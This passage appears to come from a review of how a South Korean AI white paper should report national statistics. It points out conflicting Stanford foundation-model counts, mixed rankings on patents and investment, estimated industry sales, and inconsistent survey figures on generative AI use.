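The third row involves two conflicting Stanford counts. The Stanford report that the science ministry disputed in 2024 found no Korean foundation models, but the February 2025 plan cites a Stanford count from May 2024 that puts South Korea joint third with Israel, with ten models. The counts were only a few weeks apart, so the list or the definition must have changed, possibly because of the ministry's complaint. An edition that gives only the "joint third" result should identify which Stanford count it used.

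None of these figures go past 2024. An edition covering 2025 or 2026 needs newer counts, and it should compare them only with earlier counts that used the same definition. The AI Index 2025 cannot show where South Korea stood in 2026, even if a white paper with 2026 in its title quotes it.

South Korea's rankings in the same report vary widely, so an edition of the White Paper could be accurate but misleading if it reported the country's patents and left out its investment. According to 안 and colleagues, South Korea ranked first in the world for AI patents per person in 2023, with 17.3 per 100,000 people. It ranked eleventh for private AI investment in 2024, at $1.33 billion, down from ninth the year before. More AI talent left the country than arrived, although 안 and colleagues warn that this figure comes from LinkedIn, which has only about 3 million users in South Korea.

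Even the government's own plan, from February 2025, contains contrasting results. Based on several indexes, it places South Korea in a group competing for third place with Singapore, Britain and France. It also cites a ranking of thirteenth in talent from one of those indexes, by Tortoise Media, and puts Korean technology 1.3 years behind that of the United States.

The plan puts the domestic AI industry's sales at 4.28 trillion won in 2022 and 5.2 trillion in 2023, but labels the 2023 figure an estimate. If the white paper omits that label, readers could mistake the growth of about 21% for a measured result. A later edition of SPRi's industry survey may have the final 2023 figure.

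Figures on the use of AI are the most likely to mix definitions. A 2024 comparison of surveys by NIA and the American Pew Research Center found that 33% of people in each country had used generative AI. Government figures cited in August 2026 put the number of generative AI users in South Korea at about 23 million, and also implied that roughly one person in three still did not use AI. South Korea has about 52 million people, so the first figure is less than half the population, while the second implies that about two thirds use AI. The two figures may refer to different age groups, or one may cover all AI and the other only generative AI. A reader would need the survey question and age range behind each figure before treating any of them as evidence of growth since 2024.
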